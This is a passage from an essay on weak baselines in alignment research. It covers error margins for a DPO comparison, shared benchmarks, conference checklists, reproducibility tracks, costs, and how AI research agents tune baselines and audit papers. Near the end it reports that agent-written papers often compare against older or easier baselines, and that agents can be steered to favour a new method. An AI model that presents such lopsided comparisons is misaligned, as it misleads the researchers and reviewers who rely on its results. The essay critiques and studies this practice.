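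Suppose the second row is right and σ is 2, which leaves a gain of 1.6 points. With 805 prompts and paired verdicts, the margin of error from the choice of prompts is about 2.9 points either way. A reported gain of 3.5 points exceeds that margin, so it would look significant if no other source of error were considered. If results also vary between seeds by 1 point, the margin grows to 4.0 points, and the plausible range for the remaining gain is −2.4 to 5.6 points.

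The reader should next check the source of the DPO score and look for a better published one, even though the researchers in this example ran DPO themselves. Suppose another group reports 22.0% for DPO with the same starting model, data and judge. The new method then leads the best known DPO run by only 2.0 points, which is 1.5 points less than its lead over the researchers' own run. The other group's higher score probably comes from better settings, so subtracting both these 1.5 points and the full correction for unequal search would count some of the same advantage twice. If the DPO score were copied from a paper with a different starting model, no correction of this kind would help, because the starting model alone could account for the whole gain.

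Leaving methods out of the comparison doesn't change the new method's lead over DPO, but it limits what can be concluded from that lead. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. The same lead in the invented paper would put PPO at 23.9%, level with the new method. The invented paper also has no prompted baseline, so simply asking the starting model for better answers might produce part of the gain.

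My best guess is a lead of 1 or 2 points over a well-tuned DPO, with a fair chance of no lead at all. That guess depends mainly on how good DPO's single setting was and how much its scores vary, neither of which the paper reports. Running DPO with four more settings would cost about $330, including judging, and would be more informative than any of these calculations.

### Shared benchmarks and common code

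A reader shouldn't have to do this for every paper. Researchers could instead tune the baselines once, for everybody, on the kind of shared benchmark that Rendle and colleagues recommend. A benchmark alone isn't enough, because search researchers had TREC and still used weak baselines. The Netflix Prize also rewarded people for getting better results from old methods.

Shared training code keeps differences in set-up from being mistaken for gains. Li released a codebase with 51 post-training algorithms, in which adding a method takes only a new loss function and everything else stays the same. But shared code spreads mistakes too. Li suspects that the seed bug, which involves PyTorch's data sampler, also affects other studies. Researchers still have to tune each method's settings, and SimPO's were unsuitable in Li's comparison.

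### Checklists and reproducibility tracks

Conferences have tried to change what researchers report. NeurIPS, for example, uses a checklist to ask authors how they chose hyperparameters and how much compute their experiments took. Compliance seems patchy. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked in each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers for the experiment that supported the main claim with the least compute. They could take that experiment's compute directly from the paper in only 20 cases, though some of the other 80 papers may still have given a total for the whole project.

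Code release is more common, but the code is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers, but for only 8 papers was there code behind every result it traced. The agent also reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial, so most of the findings were probably real. Iversen and colleagues note that hardly anyone verifies what authors enter in the checklists.

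Both studies cover a single year, so they can't show whether checklists improved matters, though papers may well have been worse before. In the 2018 sample that Dodge and colleagues checked, only 10% of papers reported the number of tries. Repeating that count on recent alignment papers would directly test for improvement. Neither study measured how researchers tuned their baselines.

Retests also have a more official place now that NeurIPS has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) a track of its 2026 conference (*Call for Reproducibility Papers*). The track takes both successful and failed replications, but the journal TMLR must accept a paper first. The organizers accepted 16 papers (MLRC, 2026). NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, so even a much larger track could retest only a tiny share of them.

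The challenge dates from 2018, and weak baselines have remained common since. Official status might attract more work, but it is too early to tell. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a "Refutations and Critiques" track, argues that flawed papers waste later researchers' time and divert resources from more careful work. Such a track would suit a retest that shows a famous gain to be spurious, but a better DPO score that discredits no earlier result would still be hard to publish, though it might be just as useful.

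### Who can afford the rules

The main objection to stricter requirements is that they would exclude poorly funded groups, and the costs can be substantial. On The Well, a scientific machine learning benchmark, evaluating one new architecture takes about 960 H100-hours and a sweep of four baselines takes 3,840, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At $3 an hour, these cost about $2,900 and $11,500. If reviewers demanded eight fully tuned baselines from every alignment paper, most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed couldn't take part.

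A fair comparison depends on equal tuning, which can take little compute. Trying eight settings for each of two methods takes less compute than trying 24 for one, and requiring researchers to report the number of tries for every method adds none. Rules on precision are harder for small groups to meet, because they can't run enough seeds to confirm a 2-point gain. Reviewers could accept a fair comparison with wide error bars and a modest claim. If they insist on a clear win, they give groups with small budgets a reason to neglect the baseline.

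### What AI research agents change

The costs so far leave out the labor of installing a rival method's code, finding out why it crashes and watching the runs. AI agents now do much of this work cheaply. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended research problems, each with 40 hours on one H100. The tested model chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions.

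The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model cost $282 per attempt, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models did well at work close to baseline tuning, though the problems did not test baseline tuning itself. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 submissions, and it classified many as tuned versions of known recipes or combinations of known parts, and none as containing a truly new component.

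When used as an agent, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed and was worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. When one model did both the planning and the coding, it did about three times as many training runs but was slightly more likely to mistake noise in the validation scores for improvement. A researcher who uses an agent should therefore fix the number of settings and seeds in advance.

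An agent can also set up a baseline badly. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four models to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers. The best success rates were 41% when code, data and trained models were available, 27% when the agent had to train the model, and 15% when it had to write the code. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and Opus 5.5 might do considerably better. Still, failed attempts used only 29% of their compute budget on average, and the most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. That check is essential for a baseline, because if an agent's DPO run scores well below a published one in the same set-up, the baseline is weak.

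### Have agents retested published methods?

They have, on a large scale, though mostly not in the way this subject needs. The closest case comes from outside alignment. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method. They had Claude Opus 5 build a reasonable baseline for each task, without a GPU or pretrained weights, in one script that could run for at most 30 minutes. They measured the result as

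strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep learning − trivial)

where "trivial" is the score of a rule such as always predicting the average. If the trivial rule scores 50, the published method 90 and the new baseline 88, the strength is 0.95.

The median strength was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published score. Some of these baselines were small neural networks, so they were simple only in a relative sense. Ellington and colleagues didn't rerun the original methods, and the agent could often see the score to beat in the task documentation. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can supply a missing baseline for very little money, at least where training takes little compute and a program can check the answers.

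Most other projects test whether a paper's own results can be reproduced. In July 2026, the company SAI used agents to audit all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It completed 105 reproductions, and more than 80% of the claims held up in only 8 of them, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), another Chinese report, gives the same 8 papers as a share of the 92 that had at least five checkable claims.

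A public challenge covered far more papers in less depth. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants and their coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. The organizers offered $4,000 in GPU credits for the best reproductions, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*.

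These projects can expose missing code and wrong numbers. They would mostly miss a weak baseline, because rerunning the original code reproduces a badly tuned DPO baseline along with everything else. Unlike Gorbatovski and colleagues, none of them set out to retest alignment methods with equal tuning.

### Whether agents tune baselines fairly

There is little direct evidence on whether agents tune baselines as thoroughly as new methods, and what exists is discouraging. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that many agent-written papers compare their method mainly with older or easier baselines and overlook the most relevant recent work. Human researchers do the same, and agents may have learned to do it from human-written papers.

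Benchmark designers can enforce some of the conditions for a fair comparison. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve existing training code, and the baseline is the original code run with the same hardware and twelve-hour limit. This is better than comparing against a copied score. But the original code is run unchanged, so an agent could beat it by finding a better learning rate, and the gain would appear to come from a better algorithm.

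Cheap labor from AI agents removes one excuse for weak baselines, but researchers still have an incentive to favor their new method. A researcher can tell an agent to try eight settings for every method, or to keep improving the new method until it wins, and the second instruction is more likely to produce a publishable table. Reviewers and rival groups have less reason to protect the reported gain, and they could use an agent to tune a paper's main baseline for a few hundred dollars if the data and starting model are public.
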